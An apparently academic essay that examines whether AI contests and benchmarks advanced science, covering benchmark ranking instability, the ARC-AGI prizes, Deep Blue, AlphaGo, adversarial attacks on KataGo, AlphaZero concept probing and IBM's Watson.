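For McDermott, the scientific question was which simple steps produce intelligent behaviour, and across how wide a range of situations. He was content for researchers to answer it through many small improvements, and he doubted that a single grand theory of thought would emerge.

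McDermott is convincing about blindness, but McCarthy had objected instead that chess programs lacked abilities they would need for harder problems, which is close to McDermott's own point about narrowness. McDermott also agreed that grandmasters probably do not search the way Deep Blue does. His argument allows that Deep Blue may have some intelligence, but it gives no reason to think the match revealed much about the intelligence of grandmasters.

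### Would another route have failed?

The defenders all argue from the field's success, but there is no history of AI without contests to compare it with. Hardt admits this about his own case, calling the success of benchmarks "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson" and saying that researchers got away with relying on them "mostly by sheer luck".

Donoho thinks that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, other methods would have produced many striking improvements through the same process of sharing and competing. Researchers have since built networks that are easier to explain and need much less computation, and he says these could have matched AlexNet's winning margin. If somebody had entered one in 2012, it might have attracted the thousands of hires and billions of dollars that went to deep learning.

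This argument supports holding contests but not trusting their winners, because part of a winner's later record may come from the money that followed the win. It is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's essay, which attributes the progress mainly to cheap computation, while Donoho attributes it mainly to the way researchers shared and compared their work. Computing power and sharing both grew enormously over the same years, so the history of AI alone cannot show which mattered more. Donoho estimates that the world has perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as when the smartphone era began.

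Donoho also thinks fields with all three of his practices advance faster than fields with only one or two. He may be right, but he does not measure the difference. Contests are also easiest to hold where problems have clear answers, and fields with such problems might have advanced quickly anyway.

Neural networks also show that a ranking can go out of date. In 1997 McDermott described them as one more technique "that appears to work some of the time", which was a fair summary then. By the early 2000s they had fallen out of favour because they were hard to train. According to Koch and Peterson, several kinds of method were then reasonably competitive in accuracy, so someone choosing by the scores had no strong reason to choose neural networks. They were available in 2012 partly because a small group, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had kept developing them. Hardt's evidence that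 rankings carry over from one set of images to another does not show that they hold after a thousandfold increase in computing power.

### Why the rankings became unstable

Hardt's defence of contests depends on stable rankings, and he thinks the rankings of language models are no longer stable. He gives two reasons, and also raises a separate problem that threatens testing itself.

Everyone in the ImageNet contest trained on the same images, but builders now train language models on huge collections of internet text, so nobody else knows what a model has already seen. A model may do well on a test, and even beat a stronger model, because its training happened to include many similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from cheating, because the model need not have seen the test questions themselves. They argue that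 it may explain why one family of models seems better than another.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measured how much the rankings disagree by comparing 61 models on 24 benchmarks. It used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, which means that, if there are no ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average about which model was better in roughly a quarter of pairs. In a post about the work, Zhang (2026) warns that someone choosing a model by its MMLU score might pick a different one by its score on another benchmark.

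Their remedy is to give every model the same extra training on each task before testing it. This raised the average to 0.76, which cut the disagreements to about one pair in eight. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics benchmarks with a method that needs no separate training data. So at least some of the disagreement comes from unequal preparation. But the adjusted ranking shows how good the models could become with practice, and anyone who wants to use a model as it is still needs the unadjusted score.

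Hardt's second reason is that a modern benchmark often combines many tasks into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings can always meet three modest conditions. The rule should rank A above B if every voter does, order A and B based only on how voters order those two, and not let one voter dictate the result.

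When a benchmark goes by average rank, adding a weak model can change which of two other models wins, even though their order on every task stays the same. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and loses to it on the other two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A wins. Now somebody adds a weak model, C, which comes last on the first three tasks but between B and A on the other two. B's average is still 1.6, but A's is now 1.8, so B wins.

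If all five tasks had put A above B, adding another model could not have reversed the result. Such reversals happen when tasks disagree, as they often will in a benchmark meant to cover many different abilities. Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, and found that the more the tasks disagreed, the more easily a trivial change altered the final order.

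Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real tasks may produce rankings that can be combined consistently. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for conditions under which this is possible. In one well-known case, the candidates can be lined up so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If tasks rank models this way, majority votes between pairs of models give a consistent order, but a designer has to check that they do.

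The third problem is that models are overtaking the people who grade them. Researchers increasingly use one model to judge another, but Hardt notes that such judges are biased in their own favour. Researchers can correct for this bias by comparing some of the judge's verdicts with reliable human ones. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would. A laboratory with 500 human verdicts could do no better than it would with 1,000 and no judge.

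## The case that the contests were badly designed

Other researchers agree with the critics that many contests taught the field little, but they blame how the contests were designed. They think a contest can serve science if its organisers build it around a research question. In *Empirical Methods for Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (1995) warned that experiments run without such a question rarely interest anyone except the people who ran them.

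### Races and controlled experiments

Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, complained that most experiments on problem-solving algorithms resemble track meets. He distinguished *competitive testing*, which shows which program wins, from *controlled testing*, which shows which feature causes a result by changing that feature and keeping everything else the same. Competitors add every clever device they can think of, so their entries differ in many ways and the result cannot show which device mattered.

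Suppose two programs compete to solve 200 timetabling puzzles. Program A solves 150 and program B solves 130. Unlike B, A records dead ends so that it never explores them twice. A also has faster code and a better rule for choosing what to try next. The scores don't separate the effects of these three differences, so people who conclude that recording dead ends made A win may be wrong.

To test the memory, a researcher writes one plain program with a switch that turns the memory on or off. The researcher then generates four sets of 100 puzzles, some small and some large, some loose (with plenty of spare rooms) and some tight (with barely enough). The program gets 10,000 steps for each puzzle.

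| Type of puzzle | Solved without memory | Solved with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Small, loose | 96 | 96 |
| Large, loose | 70 | 70 |
| Small, tight | 80 | 92 |
| Large, tight | 30 | 75 |

Memory makes no difference on loose puzzles and helps most on large, tight ones. If only ten of the 200 puzzles in the race were tight, memory can explain at most half of A's 20-puzzle lead, assuming it works the same way in A. The researcher can look for the rest with another switch. The finding is also useful to anyone with many tight timetables to solve, and the race could not have revealed it.

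The researcher in this example counts steps instead of seconds because Hooker wanted experimenters to measure only what their explanation predicts. Counting steps prevents a slow computer or inefficient code from distorting the comparison.

Hooker had done this kind of work on programs that search for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. These programs pick a variable, try it as true and then as false, and repeat. Some rules for picking the variable work much better than others, and Hooker and a colleague tested two explanations. The first was that good rules steer the program toward cases that probably have a solution, and the second was that they simplify the remaining problem as much as possible. The experiments refuted the first explanation and were consistent with the second. By the usual standards this did not count as a contribution, because other people had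 published faster programs.

He also thought benchmark problems were biased from the start. Researchers usually introduce new problems in a paper about a new algorithm, and they publish the paper only if the algorithm does well on them. Later algorithms have to do well on the same problems, so algorithms with different strengths tend not to get published.

Hooker considered benchmarks suitable for comparing finished products and did not want to abolish them. Controlled testing is also difficult, because researchers have to guess which features are worth varying. Hooker admitted this could take considerable insight and trial and error, but he thought scientists in other fields managed it, whereas nobody seemed able to assemble a representative set of benchmark problems.

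### McCarthy's limits on computation

McCarthy wanted to keep chess tournaments but change their rules. In *AI as Sport* he proposed admitting only programs with severe limits on computation, and suggested that a computer manufacturer might sponsor a tournament with one second per move, played on a single model of computer. He believed programs could play at champion level with far less computation than Deep Blue used. Under these limits, programmers would have to improve how their programs choose what to search.

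A time limit in seconds would have removed the easiest way to win without explaining anything. But the winner would still have combined many techniques, so Hooker's complaint would still apply. A limit in seconds also allows more computation whenever the sponsor releases a faster machine. A limit on the number of positions a program may examine would have lasted longer.

Some of the chess research McCarthy admired did not need a tournament. Barbara Liskov, for example, showed that for winning certain endgames, chess books teach something like a way to tell whether one position improves on another, rather than a procedure to follow. McCarthy thought AI would need comparisons of this kind.

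### Which conclusions a score can support

Other reformers are more concerned with what people conclude from the scores. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. Under their definition, which is based on one by Raji and colleagues, a benchmark's users take its data and score to represent some task or ability. *Position* cites Raji and colleagues' 2021 work among critiques of benchmarks that people treat as broad measures of progress. A set of questions covers only the subjects and formats its designers chose, so a high score is not evidence of general ability unless someone can explain why those questions represent the rest. Bean and colleagues' review suggests designers often cannot, since nearly half of the definitions it found were disputable.

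Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a remedy from educational testing. They say researchers should state the conclusion they want to draw, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Their example from sociology is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Interviewers had surveyed more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years, and entrants used the answers to predict what the children's lives were like at 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores from 160 models were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether someone had been laid off.

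The contest showed that many different methods predicted poorly from an unusually detailed survey, which is a useful finding. To conclude that nobody can predict how a life will turn out, we would also need to know that the models were varied enough, the dataset was large enough, and the survey asked about everything relevant. If grades depend heavily on a teacher whom the survey never asked about, for example, a better survey would give better predictions.

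This procedure limits how people can interpret a score, but competitors can still pursue a high score however they like. To change what competitors do, organisers have to build the scientific question into the contest.

### The ARC-AGI prizes

ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, is probably the best-known attempt to do so. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, defines this in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn anything a person can learn, just as efficiently. The tests are therefore meant to measure how efficiently a system can learn something new, which high skill at a familiar task does not show.

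In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. Several of the contest's rules protect the question:

- **New puzzles:** Different puzzles use different rules, and the organisers score entries on puzzles they have not published.
- **No expert knowledge:** *ARC-AGI-2* contains only tasks that people with no prior training have solved, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).
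- **Limited computation:** Contest entries run offline on limited hardware and time, much as McCarthy had wanted for chess.
- **Open methods:** ARC Prize requires official competitors to share their solutions, so other people can inspect how they won.

The leading commercial models have now beaten all three versions. By November 2026 several had scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The contest entries, which had far less computing power, took longer. In 2025 the best of 1,455 teams reached 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents a puzzle. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, and four teams passed the 85 percent threshold for the grand prize, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

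ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions and no stated goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a person new to the game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best official score rose from 0.51 percent at launch to 7.78 percent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent, and GPT-6.2 has since reached 100. The best contest entry scored 72.56 percent, so the $700,000 prize for a perfect score remains unclaimed.

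### What the ARC winners showed

To play these games, a language model needs a *harness*, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. Puzzled by the low score of its GPT-5.6 Sol in July, OpenAI switched on two settings that keep the model's earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. It reported the result in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The test was close to the experiment Hooker recommended, because the model and the games stayed the same. It shows that much of the original failure came from forgetting, and that finding will still hold after people stop competing on the games.

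OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps the comparison fair, according to the news site The Decoder. The choice of setup can change which model wins. With the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2 percent to 70.3 percent. With setups adapted to each company's system, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100 percent to 97.7 percent. Collecting more scores won't show which model learns better until people decide whether a model's memory counts as part of the model.

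Several teams also found similar ways to learn an unfamiliar game. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They reported about 99 percent on the public games without changing the models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that kept files of confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. Unlike the tournament chess programs McCarthy criticized, these methods bear directly on how a system learns something new.

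But Frieder's main conclusion supports Hooker. The high scores came from many choices about design and training, and no single component explains them. The entry used a model with 176 billion parameters, and Frieder removed parts of the network and compressed others to three bits per number to fit it onto the contest hardware. This took ingenuity, but it probably isn't the kind of scientific advance McCarthy hoped a limit on computation would encourage. The limit also covered only the contest run, not the computation already used to train the original model.

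ARC-AGI-3's measure of efficiency has a similar gap. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, but the score leaves out everything the model learned beforehand. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so it isn't obvious how much earlier learning a fair comparison should count.

Some researchers still work on the harder version of the question, in which the system starts with very little. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half and argues that ARC-AGI-1 is still unsolved as a test of learning from little data. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, and people can read every step of its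 reasoning. Neither project comes near the top of the leaderboard, but both show that research on the original question can continue after a contest has been won.

### Does every test decay?

The strongest reason to doubt the reformers is Goodhart's law. People will build systems for any test, however carefully designed, once a high score brings money or prestige. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation for one high ARC-AGI score. When a company called Poetiq built a successful ARC solver, an observer objected that it might not transfer to real problems. Poetiq replied, according to The Decoder, that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was meant for general use, a claim that an ARC score cannot test.

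Reformers usually reply that organisers should hide the test, renew it, or let people probe the systems directly.

Hiding the test stops competitors from memorising the answers, but they can still practise on thousands of similar puzzles. The organisers also have to control who may take the test and how often. *Position* notes that undisclosed private testing has helped a few companies on language-model leaderboards.

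Researchers already replace tests routinely. Many language-model benchmarks have become too easy to show which of the best models is better. *Position*, which cites a study of sixty language-model benchmarks, argues that researchers respond by making new ones without questioning the practice. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its test for early 2027, on inventing new ideas. Its new versions are easier to defend than most because it says openly that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, so closing that gap is a result. But scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than six months, which leaves little time to learn from a test before replacing it. The series has also moved from puzzles to games to invention, so scores on successive versions do not measure progress on one fixed ability.

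Direct probing, or *adversarial testing*, is harder to prepare for because a person can follow up on any weakness. It is also harder to turn into a ranking, since each system may face different questions. Questioners also need to be free to ask what they like. The Loebner Prize had human judges, but its rules forbade them to type the gibberish that would have exposed the winning program.

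## Did Deep Blue's victory explain anything about thinking?

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon hoped to explain how people find good chess moves by building a program that chose moves for the same reasons people do. The program, NSS, used goals that a chess teacher might give a beginner, such as controlling the centre of the board and not losing pieces. For each goal, a routine listed moves that served it, and the program examined only those moves. NSS played badly, though Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

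Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, hoped instead that chess would be a "wedge" into other problems that call for judgement and trial and error, such as routing telephone calls or making logical deductions. He admired the way masters ignore most moves, but wrote that he was not suggesting "we should design the strategy in our own image". He thought a computer should calculate more than a person would, because it is fast and accurate but poor at recognising things. Ensmenger is therefore only half right to present him as favouring programs that play as people do.

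Chess researchers wanted to know how people choose moves and how a machine can solve problems that seem to need judgement. A win could help answer the second question without revealing anything about the first.

### How a program looks ahead

Shannon scored a position by adding up simple features. A queen counts for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1. A weak pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth. Black's total is then subtracted from White's. The program also has to look ahead, because the score is misleading in the middle of an exchange. A player who has just taken a queen seems to be winning until the opponent takes one back.

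Shannon called a brute-force program *Type A*. It searches to a fixed depth and then chooses a move by minimax. In his example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The nine scores below are made up, but they give White's moves the same values as in his example.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +3 | +1 |
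| B | −7, +2, +5 | −7 |
| C | +6, −6, +1 | −6 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each move is worth only the lowest number in its row. White should play A, even though C could lead to +6 if Black blundered.

Alpha–beta pruning reaches the same choice with less work. Suppose the program reads the table from left to right. After the first row, it has established that A guarantees White +1. The first reply to B gives −7, so B cannot be better than A, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C gives +6, so C could still be better than A, but the second gives −6 and rules it out. The program has scored six positions instead of nine.

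Alpha–beta's savings grow quickly with depth. Ensmenger puts the average number of legal moves at 38, so looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring 38⁶ positions, or about 3 billion. If the program always happens to try the best move first, alpha–beta has to score only 2 × 38³ − 1, or about 110,000.

This arithmetic also explains why chess programs improved whenever computers did. In the best case, looking a single move further ahead takes about six times as much work (√38 ≈ 6.2). A computer six times as fast can search one move further in the same time, without anyone changing the program or learning anything new about chess. Ensmenger writes that performance rose linearly with processing power, which is true of the number of positions searched, but the depth of the search rose much more slowly.

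Shannon expected a Type A program to be slow and weak. He preferred a *Type B* program, which prunes unpromising moves and follows forcing lines, such as checks and captures, until the position settles down.

Shannon based both changes on human play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. In one session Shannon describes, the master examined 16 lines of play and 44 positions in total. The hard part was writing a rule for what to ignore. Shannon warned that the rule must not throw out moves that only look bad at first, because sacrificing a piece is sometimes the best move.

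### How tournaments favoured search

Ensmenger argues that the culture around chess mattered as much as its clear rules in leading AI researchers to choose it. Checkers, Nim and Go also have clear rules. Chess players had a standard notation, a large library of recorded games and a numerical rating for every competitor. Chess clubs already had ways to run tournaments and settle disputes, which researchers copied when they began holding computer tournaments in the mid-1960s. In 1967 MacHack Six became the first program to beat a person in official tournament play.

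Minimax suited enthusiasts who wrote their own chess programs. They needed real knowledge of chess only to write the scoring formula, and the parts of a program were fairly independent, so they could change one without breaking the others. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program, Microchess, into 1,024 bytes of memory, and versions for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies.

The decisive contest came in the early 1970s, when a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the first computer championships of the Association for Computing Machinery. Programmers then almost completely abandoned Type B. Public success also helped the field, particularly after the Lighthill report, a harsh British review of AI, damaged its funding. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. The prize depended on the result of the game, regardless of how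 the program achieved it.

Ensmenger concludes that brute-force methods distracted researchers from more productive work. His history shows convincingly how competition led the field to brute force, but it is weaker evidence that the abandoned work would have succeeded. Type B programs needed a way to recognise a promising move, and people had tried and failed to write one by hand. The neural networks that eventually learned to do this needed far more computing power than anyone had in the 1970s. Tournaments may have ended a line of research that would have made little progress for decades anyway, although steady work on it might have taught people more about why it was so hard.

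### What was inside Deep Blue

Hsu (1999), who helped build Deep Blue, recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, a leading chess computer of the early 1980s, ran perhaps a thousand times faster. This was a real experiment, and the match helped show the result, but it didn't test how people think.

Hsu and his colleagues Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane described the whole machine in a 2002 paper, *Deep Blue*. The machine had 480 custom chess chips, 16 on each of the 30 nodes of an IBM supercomputer. In the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute. This is well below the usual figure of 200 million, which Ensmenger repeats and the designers' slides for the Hot Chips conference also give as an average.

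Even at the lower rate, Deep Blue would examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes. A person examines perhaps two a second, or 360 in the same time, and the master de Groot studied needed only 44 to choose a move. The gap is so large that Deep Blue's choice of a move is poor evidence of how Kasparov would have found the same one.

In their slides, Deep Blue's designers called chip speed "secondary" and listed other aims, such as building in every scoring rule from chess books and adding new ones for every known weakness of computer players. The chip used in 1996 could recognise about 6,400 features of a position, and the 1997 version more than 8,000. The team added some of these features because of faults it had seen in the 1996 games against Kasparov. It created or adjusted most of the features and their weights by hand.

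These details complicate several of Ensmenger's claims. He cites evidence that chess programs performed better the less they knew about chess. But Deep Blue's designers added chess knowledge between the two matches, in the form of well over a thousand features, and the machine then won. They also made it faster, so the win is not evidence of how much the extra knowledge helped. Still, the added features make Deep Blue a poor example of a machine with no human knowledge, including in Sutton's account of why search wins.

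Ensmenger also treats Deep Blue as a brute-force machine, whereas the 2002 paper calls its search highly selective. Both descriptions are partly true. Deep Blue searched broadly to a minimum depth and then followed certain lines much further, such as those where one player had only one good reply. It therefore made the first of Shannon's Type B changes, pursuing forcing lines, but mostly did without the second, deciding early that a move was not worth considering. Newell, Shaw and Simon most needed to explain how a master can ignore most moves, and Deep Blue's builders had found a way to manage without that ability.

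Ensmenger's complaint about secrecy is also half right. He writes that IBM took the machine apart after the match and never revealed its workings to the satisfaction of researchers. Yet Hsu had described the chips by 1999, and the 2002 paper covers the search, the scoring and the use of recorded games. But outsiders could not run Deep Blue, so they could not do the kind of test Hooker would have wanted, switching off the deeper lines or the extra features to see which ones had mattered.

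He also repeats the joke that Deep Blue was really a machine for playing chess against Garry Kasparov. The changes made after the 1996 games partly support this. But many of the features dealt with weaknesses that computers had against all strong players, and a machine that could beat only Kasparov would still have had to play extremely good chess.

The one thing Deep Blue's win taught researchers about thinking was that strong play alone is not evidence of human-like thought. In 1973 Simon and his colleague William Chase had written that someone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue showed that this inference was wrong by playing at the champion's level with a method that no person could use. Building an even stronger program of the same kind would therefore not have answered the founding question.

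Psychologists had continued to study human players. Their work, as Ensmenger describes it, indicated that people seldom look more than one or two moves ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns. So the goal of winning seriously displaced the scientific question among people who wrote chess programs, but much less among those who studied the mind.

### Go without dividing the board

McCarthy had predicted that Go programs, unlike chess programs, would have to split the board into parts. In 2011 his prediction still looked plausible. Ensmenger noted that the best Go programs played only as well as an advanced amateur, and that some researchers hoped Go would lead to more general theories than chess had.

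Five years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. It had two kinds of neural network, one of which had learned to predict the moves of strong human players. The program used that network to decide which moves to explore, and the other to estimate who was likely to win from a given position. AlphaGo's search extended the most promising lines, which made it much closer to Shannon's Type B than to Deep Blue, except that nobody had to write the rule for recognising a good move.

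AlphaGo also played moves that experts would not have considered. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites its 37th move in one game, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. Players still discuss the move as an example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

Nobody had programmed AlphaGo to divide the board, but its networks may have learned to do so. AlphaGo's strong results do not show whether they did, just as Deep Blue's victory did not show how its choices related to Kasparov's.

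Later attacks on KataGo, a Go program of the same general kind, suggest that something was missing. From 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to find positions that KataGo misjudged. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing well above human level, although amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker let KataGo build a group in the shape of a ring and then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

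A person sees the ring as one object and can ask whether it is in danger. KataGo apparently had no reliable way to do this for groups of that shape, even though it evaluated ordinary groups superbly. This is close to the ability McCarthy had in mind, so the attacks give his view some later support. But he also predicted that programs would need this ability in order to play well, and that was wrong, because KataGo plays better than any champion without a reliable version of it.

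The failure may also have a more ordinary explanation, a gap in KataGo's experience. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so it had little chance to learn about positions that rarely come up in such games. If so, splitting the board into parts would not necessarily fix the problem. But the attacks do show that a program can beat strong opponents and still make a mistake that an amateur can understand and exploit. A tournament would probably never have exposed this mistake, because good players do not normally make the strange moves that lead to the trap.

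### Did chess have a second act?

Geneticists eventually found new uses for the fruit fly, but Ensmenger wrote that computer chess had "no such second act". He noted that people had tried changing the rules slightly to discourage brute force, but that programmers kept trying to win tournaments.

In 2017, DeepMind followed AlphaGo with AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its search was far more selective, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The same method also beat the leading program at shogi, or Japanese chess, and won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier version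 of AlphaGo, so it carried over to other games much better than Deep Blue's did.

AlphaZero still examined about 40,000 times as many positions as a person would, and its match with Stockfish was another showcase of playing strength. Researchers later shifted from asking how well it played to studying what it had learned.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network. AlphaZero suited this purpose because it had never seen a human game, so it could not have picked up the concepts by copying people. The researchers used a method called *linear probing*:

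1. They chose a concept, such as whether a player has a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop from advancing.
2. They gave the network many positions and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each position.
3. They looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that would predict the concept.
4. They compared its accuracy with that of a prediction made directly from the description of the board.

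If a concept can be predicted more accurately from the network's activity than from the board, the network has computed something relevant to the concept that was not plain in its input. McGrath and colleagues repeated this comparison at each stage of the network's processing and at many points during training. They found that many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity, although the predictions were usually incomplete.

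They also found that AlphaZero learned concepts in a rough order. Early in training, its judgement of a position depended mostly on how many pieces each side had. King safety and the pieces' freedom to move became important only later. Many concepts appeared at about the same time, when its choice of moves was changing fastest, and a second training run developed in much the same way. The order did not simply repeat the history of human chess. Still, AlphaZero arrived without human teachers at some of the ideas that players had developed over centuries, which suggests that those ideas partly reflect the game itself.

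Old-fashioned chess programs made this research easier. Their programmers had spent decades turning concepts such as king safety into formulas. That work had contributed little to the founding question, but McGrath and colleagues could use the formulas to label thousands of positions.

As the researchers acknowledge, probing shows that the network contains information about a concept, but not that it uses that information to choose a move. A probe could predict a concept successfully because the concept tends to occur alongside something else that the network does use. So the study is good evidence that AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps with ours, but only weak evidence that it plays good moves for human-like reasons.

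### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked instead for chess knowledge that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, using as few activation values as possible to limit irrelevant information. They drew on AlphaZero's search as well as its network because they were interested in plans spanning several moves.

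Many such directions would be meaningless or already familiar to players, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system that didn't already know it choose better moves. The concept also had to contain information that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. The researchers then picked positions that illustrated each remaining concept and turned them into puzzles.

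In one puzzle, most players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back row so it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. According to its analysis, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, took part. The researchers measured how often each player found AlphaZero's moves, showed them the moves it would have chosen, and then measured their performance again. All four improved. Their comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated the plans, though they had been shown only the moves, with no explanation.

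Four players are too few to show how much anyone else would learn. Agreeing with AlphaZero more often on selected puzzles also doesn't show that a player would win more games, and some of the gain may have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. But the experiment tested whether a person can take an idea from a chess machine and apply it to a new position, which the Deep Blue match could not test.

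Ensmenger's judgement was fair when he made it, but it no longer holds. Chess became a useful research subject again 20 years after Kasparov's defeat, thanks to learning methods that researchers had developed largely outside computer chess. The research question had also changed, because McGrath, Schut and their colleagues wanted to explain an existing program rather than build one to explain human thought, as Newell, Shaw and Simon had hoped to do.

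One part of Schut and colleagues' work bears on the original question. They suggest that people learn to expect certain ideas in certain kinds of position and so overlook others, whereas AlphaZero learned what is relevant without those habits. This is still a conjecture, but researchers could test it by asking strong players to think aloud, as de Groot did, and recording which plans they never consider.

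## Did Watson's quiz victory carry over to medicine?

After Deep Blue, IBM wanted another contest that would attract as much attention. Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, wrote in his slides *Building Watson* (2010) that its aims were to drive scientific advances, be relevant to IBM's customers, and capture the public's imagination with "The Next Deep Blue". Ferrucci said that an IBM vice president was in a restaurant when the other diners rushed to a television to watch Ken Jennings, who was partway through a 74-game winning streak on *Jeopardy!*. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) reports that the vice president wondered whether a computer could compete.

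The scientific question was how to build a program that responds to ordinary-language questions on any subject with exact answers instead of lists of documents. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) asked whether a computer could do this as well as the best people, and what technology it would take. They wrote that winning would not settle everything about question answering. Ferrucci recalled in *ASK Magazine* that he had recruited scientists by telling them they could publish papers for five years without grappling with a big question, whereas on this project even failure would be useful because they could explain why existing methods were not good enough.

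In *Jeopardy!*, three players hear a clue and the first to press a buzzer may answer. A wrong answer costs money, so players need to judge before they buzz whether they know the answer. For Watson's match, IBM and the show's producers left out clues that used pictures or sound and clues that the host had to explain.

### How Watson answered a clue

Watson ran on software called DeepQA, which searched a stored library of encyclopedias, news articles, books and other texts. Watson had no internet access during the game. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate part of the process with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

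1. DeepQA analyses the question. It parses the grammar and looks for words that indicate what kind of answer to find, in this case "he". It can also split a complicated clue into simpler ones.
2. It searches its library in many different ways and collects several hundred candidate answers. At this stage the aim is to avoid missing the right one, which was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of questions. A quick filter then picks out roughly 100 for closer study.
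3. It searches again for evidence about each candidate and finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs rate the evidence. One counts the words that the clue and the sentence share, and another measures the longest stretches that match. Ford and Nixon score almost the same on both. A third program compares the grammar, recognises that Nixon was the person pardoned, and gives him the higher score.
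4. It merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe".
5. It ranks the answers and estimates the probability that the best one is right. To do this it uses a model trained on old questions with known answers, which has learned how much weight each score deserves.

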